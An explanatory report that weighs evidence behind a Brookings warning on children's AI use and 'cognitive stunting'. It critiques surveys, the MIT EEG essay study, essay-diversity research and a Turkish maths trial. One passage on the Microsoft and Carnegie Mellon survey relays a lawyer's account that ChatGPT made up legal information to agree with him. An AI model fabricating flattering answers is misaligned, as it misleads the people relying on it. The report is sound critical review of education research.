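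Their theory also casts doubt on "atrophy", the report's word for the harm. Bjork and Bjork reject the old idea that memories decay when people don't use them. They think the knowledge remains but becomes hard to reach, and that people relearn it more easily if they once knew it well. By this account, adults who stop writing essays could recover much of the skill they seem to have lost, but children who never learned to write essays would have to learn from scratch.

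### From cognitive decline to cognitive stunting

Winthrop drew a similar distinction in her commentary of 19 May 2026. She wrote that she and her co-authors had debated what to call the harm and had used "cognitive offloading" and "cognitive decline" because participants did. She now thought neither term "fully captures the risk". In her view, "offloading" is too broad because it would cover buying food in a shop instead of foraging for it. "Decline" usually means the loss of abilities in old age, whereas children are still building theirs.

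Winthrop proposed "cognitive stunting" instead, for when a child never fully develops an ability because AI did the practice. She wrote that children can't learn to ride a bicycle by having someone else pedal. She had first used the idea in public at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, the month the report came out. Kelly and Burkell had made the same distinction in October 2025, when they called the failure to acquire skills a "deeper risk" than the erosion of existing ones.

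The new term, "stunting", changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a girl scores 50 on a reasoning test at age 11 and 60 at age 13. Her score has not declined, but if she would have scored 70 without AI, her development has fallen 10 points short. Researchers can find a decline by comparing a child with her earlier self. Nobody can observe how she would have developed without AI, so to find stunting they have to estimate it from similar children or from a norm for her age.

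Stunting probably describes the report's concern more accurately than decline does, but it is harder to disprove. Evidence that students are still improving would count against decline, but someone who believes in stunting could always reply that they should have improved more. Stunting can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand how much growth is normal.

American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with norms for their age since 1977, and they treat slow growth as a reason to investigate rather than as a diagnosis. Winthrop asked whether a similar chart exists or could exist for thinking. She suggested that Congress look into it and named several existing tools to examine, but did not claim that any of them would work.

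### What existing measures could detect

One of these is the NIH Toolbox, a set of short tests connected with the US National Institutes of Health. Its norms cover ages 7 to over 85, and a companion version covers ages 3 to 6. Rehab Measures Database's *NIH Toolbox for Assessment of Neurological and Behavioral Function* lists the abilities in the Toolbox's cognition battery as attention, working memory, executive function (control of one's attention and impulses), language and processing speed.

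Children take these tests without AI, as a study of stunting requires. The Toolbox could show that children's vocabulary was growing unusually slowly, perhaps because they read less, or that their control of attention was weak for their age. It doesn't test whether they can choose a claim, judge evidence or revise an argument. The 13-year-old in the example could score normally on every test and still be unable to write the essay, so normal scores wouldn't rule out stunting in the abilities most central to the report.

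Norms can also hide a change that affects everyone. If the Toolbox's publishers based new norms on children who had all grown up with chatbots, a shortfall shared by the whole generation would look normal.

Low scores can also mislead, because some healthy children will do badly on at least one test by chance. If seven tests were independent, about 30% of children (1 − 0.95⁷) would score in the bottom 5% on at least one. The real share is lower because children who do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Cognitive Weaknesses or Impairments on the NIH Toolbox Cognition Battery* (2025) examines how common low scores are in the Toolbox's normative sample and proposes ways of classifying them.

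Winthrop's other main candidate is the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, the largest long-term study of American children's health and brain development. According to its *ABCD Protocol Summary* (2023), 21 research sites invited more than 10,000 children aged 9 and 10 to take part, and researchers will follow them into young adulthood. The children take seven Toolbox tasks, and the study releases both raw and age-corrected scores.

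The study had reached its six-year follow-up by October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so it has years of scores from before the participants could have used it. Researchers could check whether the teenagers who became heavy users were already developing more slowly, which they couldn't do with a survey taken today. The University of Maryland's *Parents Typically Track Children’s Growth* reports that the data are now open to researchers worldwide.

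But children who joined at 9 or 10 were 15 or 16 at that follow-up, so the study can provide evidence about teenagers who first used chatbots in secondary school, but not about children who start at 8. It would also need good records of AI use. *Youth screen use in the ABCD® study* (Bagot, Tomko and colleagues, 2022) describes how the study tracks screen use through children's own reports, and a teenager may not remember which assignments a chatbot helped with, let alone how much thinking it replaced. Some participants took tests remotely on their own devices, with a substitute for one of the attention tasks, so part of any change in their scores could come from the change of test.

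Even a clear shortfall wouldn't show that AI caused it. Marek (2026) found that neighbourhood social and economic conditions were the main influence on differences in brain organisation among ABCD participants, possibly through sleep and stress. If children in poorer neighbourhoods also use AI differently, a careless researcher could mistake the effects of neighbourhood for effects of AI. Winthrop herself asked how to account for social media, lack of exercise and poor sleep.

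### What the loop predicts

If the dependence loop works as the report describes, students who rely on AI should do worse on unaided tests than similar students who don't, though their coursework may be just as good or better. A large gap between coursework and test scores would be stronger evidence of dependence than a low test score alone, because students who were already weak would tend to do badly on both without help.

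Harm should also increase the more a student uses AI in place of thinking. Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of such use, since a student can copy an answer in 30 seconds or spend an hour arguing with the chatbot about the slave trade. Heavier users could also do worse in surveys without AI having harmed them, if struggling students use it more.

If the report is right, offloading should harm younger children more than older ones, because they have developed fewer thinking skills. Comparing teenage and adult beginners in the same subject would help show whether the harm is due to age or inexperience. If the adults were harmed just as much, the report's argument about developing brains would look weaker, but its argument about practice would still hold.

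Finally, a student's reliance on AI should grow from one year to the next. The student should hand over more of each assignment and find it harder to start alone, even if the work gets no more difficult. A rise in use across all students wouldn't be enough to show this, since chatbots have also become better and more widely available. Researchers would have to follow individual children. If weaker skills drive further use, the children who fell furthest behind on unaided tests one year should increase their use the most the next.

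## Surveys that link AI use to weaker critical thinking

The easiest way to look for the pattern that the dependence loop predicts is to survey many people about how much they use AI and how well they think. Researchers published two such surveys in 2025.

In her Brookings commentary on cognitive stunting, Winthrop wrote that "one large study" had linked AI use to lower critical thinking scores, especially among young people who relied on AI. She didn't name the study, but the description fits Gerlich's survey, *AI Tools in Society* (2025). According to an editor's note, a generative AI tool searched for the commentary's sources and Winthrop checked the output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed people who use AI at work. The Brookings report "gave credence" to this study,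 according to Rogelberg (2026) in the Fortune article *America's math and reading scores tanked after schools ditched textbooks for screens*.

Burns and colleagues name neither survey on the report's web page or in their slides, and Rogelberg may have meant only that the report and the Microsoft study agree. But the report's wording suggests that Burns and colleagues knew the Microsoft paper. It says that students who rely on AI for writing skip "forming logical arguments and understanding subject matter". Lee and colleagues had already used almost the same phrase about novices, "constructing logical arguments and understanding subject matter". Unless both took the phrase from a third source, it probably came from Lee and colleagues, who used it in their review of earlier research, not to report a finding of their survey.

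### Gerlich's survey of adults in the UK

Michael Gerlich, of SBS Swiss Business School, recruited people in the UK through social media and analysed 666 responses. The youngest group, aged 17 to 25, had 110 people, and 235 people were 46 or older. A few of the 17-year-olds may still have been at school, but this was essentially a survey of adults. They were unusually well educated, with nearly half holding a doctorate and another 27% a master's degree.

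Participants answered 23 questions, most of them on a six-point scale. To measure AI use, Gerlich asked how often people used tools such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and how much they relied on them for decisions. His measure therefore covers much more than chatbots. His five questions about offloading are about Google, smartphones and digital devices in general, and don't mention AI. In one of them, he asked whether technology has made it faster to find information, which people could agree with even if they offload very little.

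In the questionnaire Gerlich published, participants describe their own critical thinking, although Winthrop's word "scores" suggests that they took a test. Gerlich says he drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 that require written answers, but his questionnaire has only eight questions about critical thinking. In all eight, people describe themselves, for example by saying how often they evaluate their sources or how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. Someone who is overconfident about recognising fake news would therefore get a higher score than someone who is realistic about it.

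Four of the eight questions are also about how people treat information from AI. A person who uses AI for simple facts and rarely doubts the answers would score badly on these, even if they reasoned well about everything else. This could account for some of the link between AI use and low scores without any loss of ability.

Gerlich reports the link as a correlation, a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two things go together. A correlation near zero means that they have little to do with each other (at least in a straight line), and a negative one means that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. His article gives two different sets of correlations for the same three pairs:

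| Pair | Full table of correlations | Summary table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Both sets link greater AI use to weaker critical thinking, but one shows a much stronger link. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other could account for, which is 24% for −0.49 and 46% for −0.68. Gerlich also ran a regression that used AI use and several other answers to predict critical thinking, and it explained 24.4% of the variation. A regression that includes AI use must explain at least as much as AI use does alone. If he used the same measure of critical thinking throughout, this result is compatible with −0.49 but not with −0.68.

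In the regression, people who relied more on AI for decisions rated their critical thinking higher than people who relied on it less but answered the other questions similarly. This doesn't fit the theory. Such results can occur when several questions measure nearly the same thing, so this one isn't good evidence that relying on AI helps, but it is a reason not to read much into the individual numbers.

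Gerlich also tried a more flexible model, which explained 37% of the variation in the data he fitted it to. In cross-validation, which tests a model on people left out of the fitting, it explained about 12%. AI use and the other answers therefore only modestly predicted how a new person would rate their own critical thinking.

### Age, education and a correction

In Gerlich's survey, participants aged 17 to 25 used AI more, offloaded more of their thinking and rated their critical thinking lower than those aged 46 and over. This offers limited support for the Brookings report's prediction that offloading harms younger people more, because the report is about children and Gerlich compared younger adults with older ones. Younger adults have also had less time to get degrees and less practice at judging sources, so they might have scored lower even without AI.

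Age could also explain part of the overall correlation. If young adults use more AI because they are young, and score lower because they are inexperienced, then AI use and low scores will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Gerlich writes that his regression controlled for demographic variables. Those he lists include education but not age.

People with more education rated their critical thinking higher, with a correlation of 0.34, and they used AI less. Gerlich suggests that education may also protect people from some of the harm. In his interviews with 50 participants, a person with a doctorate described always evaluating what AI produced, while a high school graduate said they didn't have the time or skills to verify it. The statistical evidence for protection is weak, though. The regression gives AI use a coefficient of −1.76, and each step up in education offsets this by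 0.02, so the three steps from "some college" to a doctorate would offset 0.06.

A correction published in the journal *Societies* in September 2025 is another reason for caution about the results on education. A table about "deep thinking activities" had duplicated the table about critical thinking. The deep thinking measure was a single question about how often people do things like reading books, solving puzzles and debating. In *Correction* (2025), Gerlich supplied a new table and stated that his conclusions were unaffected.

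The new table still has a problem, because its main figures for education match the critical thinking table, although the two are supposed to describe different things. The figures also imply that education explains about 86% of the variation in deep thinking, which would be extraordinary for any survey. Another test in the same article, which compares people's ranks, implies about 2%. At least one of these must be wrong, and the correction doesn't show which.

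### Whether AI use or weak thinking comes first

If the correlation is real and the questions measure what they are supposed to, AI might be weakening people's thinking. But people who already find thinking hard might instead be choosing AI more often, which is called reverse causation. The invented example below shows why a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

| Person | Days of AI use per week | Score now | Earlier score if AI weakens thinking | Earlier score if weaker thinkers choose AI |
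|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ben | 2 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Chloe | 4 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Dev | 6 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

A survey taken today records only the days of AI use and the current score. The correlation between them is −1, the strongest possible, whether Dev has lost 30 points because of AI or has lost none and uses AI because he already had trouble with the work. Real data would be messier, and AI use could both lower scores and result from trouble with the work, as in the dependence loop.

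Gerlich's mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between AI use and weaker critical thinking runs through offloading, but it doesn't settle whether AI use causes the harm. Gerlich found that people one point higher on AI use were 0.42 points lower on critical thinking. Among people who offloaded equally, the difference was 0.17. He attributes the other 0.25, about 60% of the total, to offloading.

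But the researcher has to choose the order of events before doing the calculation. Gerlich's summary table gives the correlations needed to try both orders. If AI use comes first, the part of the link that does not run through offloading is (−0.68 + 0.72 × 0.75) / (1 − 0.72²), or about −0.29. That leaves 57% of the link running through offloading, close to his own result. If weak critical thinkers instead offload more, and this leads them to use AI, the same correlations give offloading a share of 53%. The analysis therefore supports the reverse order nearly as well as Gerlich's.

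(The correlations in his full table would put the share below 40% if AI use comes first. His mediation result therefore fits one set of correlations, while his regression fits the other.)

Gerlich acknowledges that he relied on self-reports and that his sample may be biased, and he calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over several years. He is less careful elsewhere in the article, where he writes that his analyses "demonstrate that high AI tool usage negatively impacts critical thinking". Winthrop's phrase "associated with" is closer to what Gerlich found.

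### The Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey

Lee and colleagues studied when people think critically while using AI at work, and whether AI makes this easier or harder. Through an online recruitment platform, they surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. All were adults who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and about 72% were under 35. Each described three real tasks, which produced 936 usable examples.

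The workers reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. For each task, they also rated how AI had changed the effort required for six mental activities from Bloom's taxonomy. The percentages below exclude examples where the worker said the activity wasn't relevant.

| Activity | Less effort with AI | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling information | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and understanding ideas | 79% | 5% |
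| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | 16% |

Evaluation stands out because AI gave people something new to check, its own output. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it made up information to agree with him, so he had to spend time verifying its answers. Lee and colleagues describe a general shift from doing a task to overseeing it. That shift may be reasonable for a lawyer who already knows how to find the law, but not for a student still learning to write essays.

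For each extra point of confidence in AI's ability to do a task, on a five-point scale, the odds that a worker reported thinking critically fell by half. That would lower the chance from the average of 59% to about 42%. For each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task, the odds rose by about 30%, which would raise the chance from 59% to about 65%.

This fits the Brookings argument that beginners are at more risk than experts. Fifty-eight of the workers described difficulty checking AI's answers, in some cases because they didn't know enough about the subject, and a 13-year-old would know even less about most subjects. But confidence isn't the same as knowledge, as Lee and colleagues point out, and a student can be confident and wrong. They also state that their analysis "does not establish causation". People may stop checking because they trust AI, or they may trust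 it because they have never checked it carefully enough to find the mistakes.

Forty-four workers said they lacked the time to think critically, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Others thought the task was too trivial to bother. These workers presumably could have thought harder but chose not to, so their answers don't show that they had lost the skill.

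The effort ratings are also ambiguous. People who say that AI made analysis easier might have done the same amount of analysis with some help, or they might have done less. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused an easier task with easier critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the AI's output.

The press made the study sound more like a test of ability. Fortune (2025) reported that it found leaning too much on AI "is associated with weaker critical thinking", and Rogelberg later described it as linking AI use to worse critical thinking skills. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure anyone's skills, and since every participant used AI at least weekly, they couldn't compare users with non-users. They do warn in their introduction that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared", but there they are summarising a 1983 essay by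 Lisanne Bainbridge.

### Surveys of students

Neither survey provides much evidence about the schoolchildren whom Burns and colleagues studied. Lee and colleagues surveyed nobody under 18, and any minors in Gerlich's sample would have been 17. Both surveys also rely entirely on what people said about themselves.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities for *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported reflecting less, feeling less need to understand the material and thinking less critically in their coursework. The researchers suggest that these weaker habits could lead to more reliance on AI, creating a cycle much like the dependence loop.

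They also found, to their surprise, that students who were confident with computers, enjoyed technology and tolerated risk were more prone to disengage. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that confident workers thought more critically, because being good with computers is different from being good at the task. A student might be an expert user of chatbots and still not know enough physics to notice a mistake in the answer. Previous experience with AI didn't protect students either, which casts doubt on the idea that they will learn to use it well simply by using it.

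Choudhuri and colleagues also relied on self-reports, and they assumed in their statistical model that trust and use affect thinking habits. Students who were never very interested in understanding their coursework might instead have taken up AI more eagerly. The Common Sense Media surveys did reach children of the right age, but they covered use and perceived effects and didn't test anyone's thinking.

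Following individual children over time, which a test of the dependence loop would require anyway, would also help show whether AI use or weaker thinking came first. Researchers could compare children who started with the same score on an unaided test. If those who had AI do more of their thinking improved less over the next year, it would be less likely that weaker thinking had led to the heavier AI use.

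Such a study could still mislead if something else changed during the year. For instance, a child who became depressed might hand more homework to a chatbot and also learn less. Randomised trials reduce this problem because they assign access to AI at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports such trials with 1,222 people.

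## Experiments on essay writing: brain activity, memory and range of ideas

In an experiment, researchers decide who uses AI, whereas in a survey, people who find thinking hard may choose to use it more often. The best-known experiment on writing with ChatGPT comes from the MIT Media Lab. Winthrop cited it without naming it in her commentary on cognitive stunting. Burns and colleagues also used a comparison of human and ChatGPT essays to argue that AI makes students' ideas more alike.

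### The MIT experiment

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays on prompts from the SAT, an American university admissions test. They assigned each person to one of three groups, and everyone kept the same tool for three sessions. In a fourth session, some people from two of the groups swapped.

| Group | Sessions 1–3 | Session 4 |
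|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 people wrote with ChatGPT | 9 wrote without any tool |
| Search engine | 18 people wrote with Google | did not take part |
| Brain-only | 18 people wrote without any tool | 9 wrote with ChatGPT |

The sessions took place over four months, and people had 20 minutes for each essay. The search group helps separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of looking things up.

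All the participants were adults, aged 18 to 39 according to *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna nevertheless told TIME magazine that "developing brains are at the highest risk". That may be true, but her experiment couldn't test it because it included no children.

In a detailed critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out that participants complained of being short of time. People in a hurry may rely on ChatGPT more than they would if they had an evening to finish an essay, though many students do write their essays in a hurry.

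### What the brain recordings showed

Participants wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset while they wrote. In EEG, electrodes on the scalp pick up the tiny voltages that arise when large numbers of brain cells fire together. It tracks changes in this activity to within thousandths of a second but shows only roughly where in the brain they happen. Researchers usually split the signal into frequency bands, such as alpha (about 8 to 12 cycles per second) and beta (about 12 to 30).

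Kosmyna and colleagues focused on connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly the signal at one electrode influences the signal at another. They found that connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people writing without tools, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. They concluded that the more a tool did for people, the less their brains were engaged.

This finding describes people's brain activity during the task, and only an unaided test could show whether they had lost any ability. The ChatGPT users were also doing a different task from the others. Andrew Chow reported in TIME that they often resorted to copying and pasting by the end of the study, and there is no reason to expect pasting a paragraph to involve as much brain activity as composing one.

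Lower connectivity may not mean that people were less engaged. Stanković and colleagues suggest it could reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. They also think ChatGPT might make people more persistent by sparing them frustration, and that Kosmyna and colleagues paid too little attention to this possibility.

The statistics behind the connectivity results are hard to check. The headset recorded from 32 places on the scalp, which gives 32 × 31 = 992 possible connections if each direction counts separately. If the choice of tool made no difference, testing each connection at the usual 5% threshold would still find a "significant" difference in about 50 of them, and researchers can repeat the tests in every frequency band. Kosmyna and colleagues report using a standard correction for this problem. But Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell from the description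 whether Kosmyna's team had applied it consistently, or how they had selected the analyses they ran (up to 1,000).

Stanković and colleagues also object to how the MIT team counted connections. The team called a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count shows how often one group had the stronger connection but is a poor measure of how strong connectivity was overall. By this count, the ChatGPT group was ahead of the brain-only group in the beta band and ahead of the search group in some bands, so the ranking of the three groups doesn't hold in every band.

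The sample was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study like this would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which by the same method would require about 100 people, nearly twice as many as took part. Small studies often miss real effects, and the effects they detect tend to look larger than they are. Some of the results for individual essay topics are based on only two to four essays per group.

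Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* carried similar warnings from scientists soon after the study came out. Gold's *A Masterclass in Scientific Skepticism* describes a podcast episode in which the neuroscientist Ashley Juavinett and the psychologist Cat Hicks were suspicious of the study's brain maps. Such images may have helped make the study famous. Learning and the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap* argues that even habitual sceptics accepted the study too readily, because it involved neuroscience and confirmed what many people already believed.

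### Remembering one's own essay

After each essay, the researchers interviewed the participants and asked them to quote a sentence from it. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group couldn't quote one correctly, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, even in a sample this small. The result fits what teachers told Brookings about students who can't recall work they have just handed in.

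The search group had weaker connectivity than those who wrote without tools but could quote their essays just as well, so weaker connectivity didn't go with worse memory in their case. Stanković and colleagues add that this is hard to reconcile with the theory that delegating more always does more harm, because the search group delegated some of the work and showed no loss. The generation effect is a likely explanation, since people who search still have to write their own sentences.

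Quoting a sentence is a narrow test, though, because a person can forget an essay's wording and still understand its argument. Chatbots may also write more complicated sentences, which are harder to remember word for word. Stanković and colleagues note that the MIT team asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test of understanding, but didn't report the answers. After the first session, participants also knew they would be asked to quote their essays and could prepare for it.

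*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar gap in programming. Researchers gave undergraduates three introductory tasks in C. Some could use ChatGPT and others only web search. Among the 55 students in the analysis, those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the code, compared with 69% for the others, but they recalled less when tested straight afterwards. They also credited themselves with only 45% of the code they submitted.

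The researchers tested recall again 48 hours later and found no significant difference in how much the two groups had forgotten since the first test, though with 55 students they could have missed a modest one. The result suggests that the ChatGPT users took in less to begin with and then forgot at about the normal rate, which fits Roytburg's explanation of "digitally induced amnesia".

A chatbot that makes people do more of the work might help if the problem is that they take in too little. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six deliberately inconvenient chatbots and tried them with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made people draft their own answer before it replied, another gave only one sentence at a time, and a third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once.

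Compared with an ordinary chatbot, all six took longer, felt like more work and gave people a stronger sense that the writing was theirs. The effects on memory were less consistent, and Chen and Gero concluded that extra effort isn't enough by itself. It seemed to help when people spent it on the content, and to get in the way when they had to spend it on managing the interface, such as by holding down four keys. The study also shows that people can feel a text is more their own without remembering it much better, so a sense of ownership is a poor substitute for a memory test.

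### When the groups swapped tools

The fourth session of the MIT experiment comes closest to testing whether the effects of ChatGPT outlast its use. Nine people who had written three essays with ChatGPT now wrote one without it, and nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues report reduced alpha and beta connectivity in the former ChatGPT users and interpret it as "under-engagement". Those who switched to ChatGPT remembered more, and their brain activity resembled that of the search group.

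If this is right, it would suggest that students should learn to write essays themselves before they use AI to write them. But only 18 of the 36 people in the two groups completed the session, nine from each, so one person's answer shifts a group's percentage by 11 points. Those who came back may also have differed from those who didn't.

The participants were also writing on topics they had written about before. Those who had first written without tools had already worked out their own arguments, so it isn't surprising that they remembered more, whichever tool they used the second time. Stanković and colleagues say the experiment needed another group that returned to a familiar topic but kept the same tool. Without one, it is hard to separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic.

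Practice could explain the brain recordings as well. The former ChatGPT users were writing their first unaided essay of the study, while the brain-only group had already written three. Winthrop also worries about missed practice, but missing three 20-minute essays is very different from missing years of schoolwork. Participants might have caught up after one or two more unaided essays.

The paper is also inconsistent about this session. According to Stanković and colleagues, the results section says the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, while the discussion says the opposite. The abstract agrees with the discussion. One figure also refers to a nonexistent group that moved from writing without tools to using a search engine. These may be simple slips, but which group quoted more accurately is central to what the session is supposed to show.

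### What "cognitive debt" means

Kosmyna and colleagues call the problem "cognitive debt". On their theory, a person who lets AI do the thinking saves effort now but later questions less, is less creative and is easier to manipulate. Their paper's subtitle refers to the "accumulation" of this debt. To show that, researchers would need to find harms that grow with use and remain after people stop. The theory therefore depends heavily on the fourth session, which is its weakest evidence but the only part of the experiment that looks at what happens after people stop.

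The term "cognitive debt" has since acquired other meanings. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the metaphor to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared releasing immature code to going into debt. The paper also says that Choudhuri and colleagues use the term for a cycle in which students delegate more as their skills weaken, while Storey, a software researcher, uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system.

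Winthrop chose the term "stunting" over "cognitive debt" and "decline". She was less careful in summarising the experiment. In her Brookings commentary, she wrote that people who used ChatGPT had lower brain engagement, as the MIT team reported, but also that they produced work of "lower quality". The MIT team does claim, in a passage quoted by Learning and the Brain, that the ChatGPT group did worse in "scoring". But Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that using ChatGPT made people perform worse, and they call for a more systematic comparison of the essays by teachers and AI.

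The larger problem is that Winthrop presented a prediction as a result. Winthrop wrote that the essays reflected "diminished critical inquiry, increased vulnerability to manipulation, decreased creativity" and the absorption of shallow or biased views. In the paper, Kosmyna and colleagues predict these as long-term harms of cognitive debt. They did not measure whether anyone had become easier to manipulate, and an essay written in 20 minutes could hardly show it.

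The MIT team had tried to prevent this kind of exaggeration in the press. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", because the paper doesn't use them. In an interview with TIME, however, Kosmyna called the idea of bringing ChatGPT into kindergartens "absolutely bad and detrimental".

She also told TIME that she had released the findings before peer review because she thought the matter was urgent. Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in the FAQ that a review had begun and that such reviews can take from four months to two years. Stanković and colleagues praised the team for collecting a valuable dataset and offered their criticisms partly to help prepare the paper for publication. Better reporting would address many of their points, but it couldn't add participants to the fourth session. Evangelista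 (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, goes further and argues that the study relies on a flawed conception of knowledge and has technical weaknesses.

### Two to eight times as many ideas

The MIT team also found that essays written with the same tool tended to have similar phrases and topics. Roytburg writes in Fortune that, according to the Brookings report, each additional human essay contributed "two to eight times more unique ideas" than ChatGPT's essays did.

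The figure almost certainly comes from *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, by Moon, Green and Kushlev. They analysed 2,200 college admissions essays, some by people and some by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and measured what each additional essay added. The phrase "two to eight" isn't in their abstract, but they report there that the gap grew as they included more essays, which would explain why Brookings gives a range.

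They call their measure the diversity growth rate. The invented example below shows the principle with four essays by different people and four by a chatbot, all about overcoming a challenge. For simplicity, each essay has three ideas, and an idea counts as new only if no earlier essay in the same column contains it.

| Essay | Ideas in the human essay | New | Ideas in the chatbot's essay | New |
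|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | injury, teamwork, patience | 3 | injury, perseverance, growth | 3 |
| 2 | emigration, learning a language, patience | 2 | failed exam, perseverance, growth | 1 |
| 3 | caring for a grandfather, cooking, learning a language | 2 | injury, perseverance, teamwork | 1 |
| 4 | a stammer, local radio, teamwork | 2 | failed exam, growth, teamwork | 0 |

After the first essay, the three other people's essays add six new ideas, while the chatbot's next three add two. Every essay has three ideas, so a teacher who read only one from each column would not notice the chatbot's lack of variety.

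The ratio also depends on what counts as a separate idea. If emigration and learning a language counted as one idea, the people would add only five new ideas, and the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.5. A figure such as "eight times" therefore depends on the method and the number of essays, and may not hold for people and chatbots in general.

Moon and colleagues tried to make GPT-4's essays more varied by changing its instructions and settings, but the gap remained, so a dull prompt is less likely to be the explanation. The comparison is slightly unusual because many people wrote the human essays, while GPT-4 wrote all the others. A single person who wrote hundreds of admissions essays would also start to repeat themselves. The comparison is still relevant to schools, where a whole class may put the same question to the same chatbot.

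The study compares texts written by people with texts written by a machine, so it can't show how using AI affects a student's creativity. A student might take one idea from a chatbot and develop it in a way that nobody else would, or might copy the whole essay and stop looking for ideas. Moon and colleagues also accept that a chatbot's writing can be as creative as a person's, or more so, when judged one piece at a time. Each student could therefore hand in a better essay than before while the class produced fewer ideas overall.

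### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

Some of the same researchers have since compared college applicants' personal statements from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Impersonal Statements*, an early version of the work, covered 83,160 applicants. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were more alike. It is as if applicants who once wrote about different things now wrote about "fortitude", "tenacity" and "grit", which are different words for similar ideas. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, extended the comparison to 372,793 applicants.

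With samples this large, the differences between years are unlikely to be due to chance. But comparing years can't show which applicants used AI, and other things changed in the same period. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which gave some applicants a new reason to write about their backgrounds.

A later version of *Impersonal Statements* therefore included a controlled experiment, in which AI-assisted essays again had more varied words but more similar ideas. This is better evidence about students than the GPT-4 comparison, because people were writing with AI's help. However, it does not show how many ideas they could come up with afterwards on their own.

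In the admissions data, ideas converged most among applicants from outside the cultural mainstream. These applicants may have had the most unusual ideas, so a chatbot that steers everyone towards the same few themes would change their essays most.

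## Classroom and laboratory trials: what students can do without the AI

In a survey, students who use AI may do worse because struggling students were more likely to choose it. Researchers can rule out this explanation by randomly choosing which students may use a chatbot. Chance can still make the groups uneven, but this is less likely with larger groups, and researchers can calculate how big a gap chance would plausibly produce.

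Testing students without the AI matters as much as assigning them to groups at random, because a chatbot can improve their performance, in Bjork and Bjork's sense, without any learning. A trial that does both is the strongest available check on the Brookings warning.

Four of the studies below were public in time for Brookings to include in its research review: a mathematics trial in Turkey, a trial of essay writing, an English trial of reading and a large meta-analysis. Brookings may not have based its warning on them, however. The other studies appeared while Brookings was finishing its report or after it came out, so they are best treated as outside evidence.

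### High school mathematics in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial with schoolchildren. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper on it, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school took part in the autumn of 2023. They attended four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic the class had already studied, then the students worked on practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and marks for both counted towards students' grades.

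The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had laptops with "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to tutor students and do as they asked. The remaining classes had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers supplied the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes for GPT Tutor.

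The table shows average scores out of 100, with the estimated effect of each chatbot added to the average for books and notes.

| Group | Practice score | Difference from books and notes | Unaided exam score | Difference from books and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | – | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | −1% |

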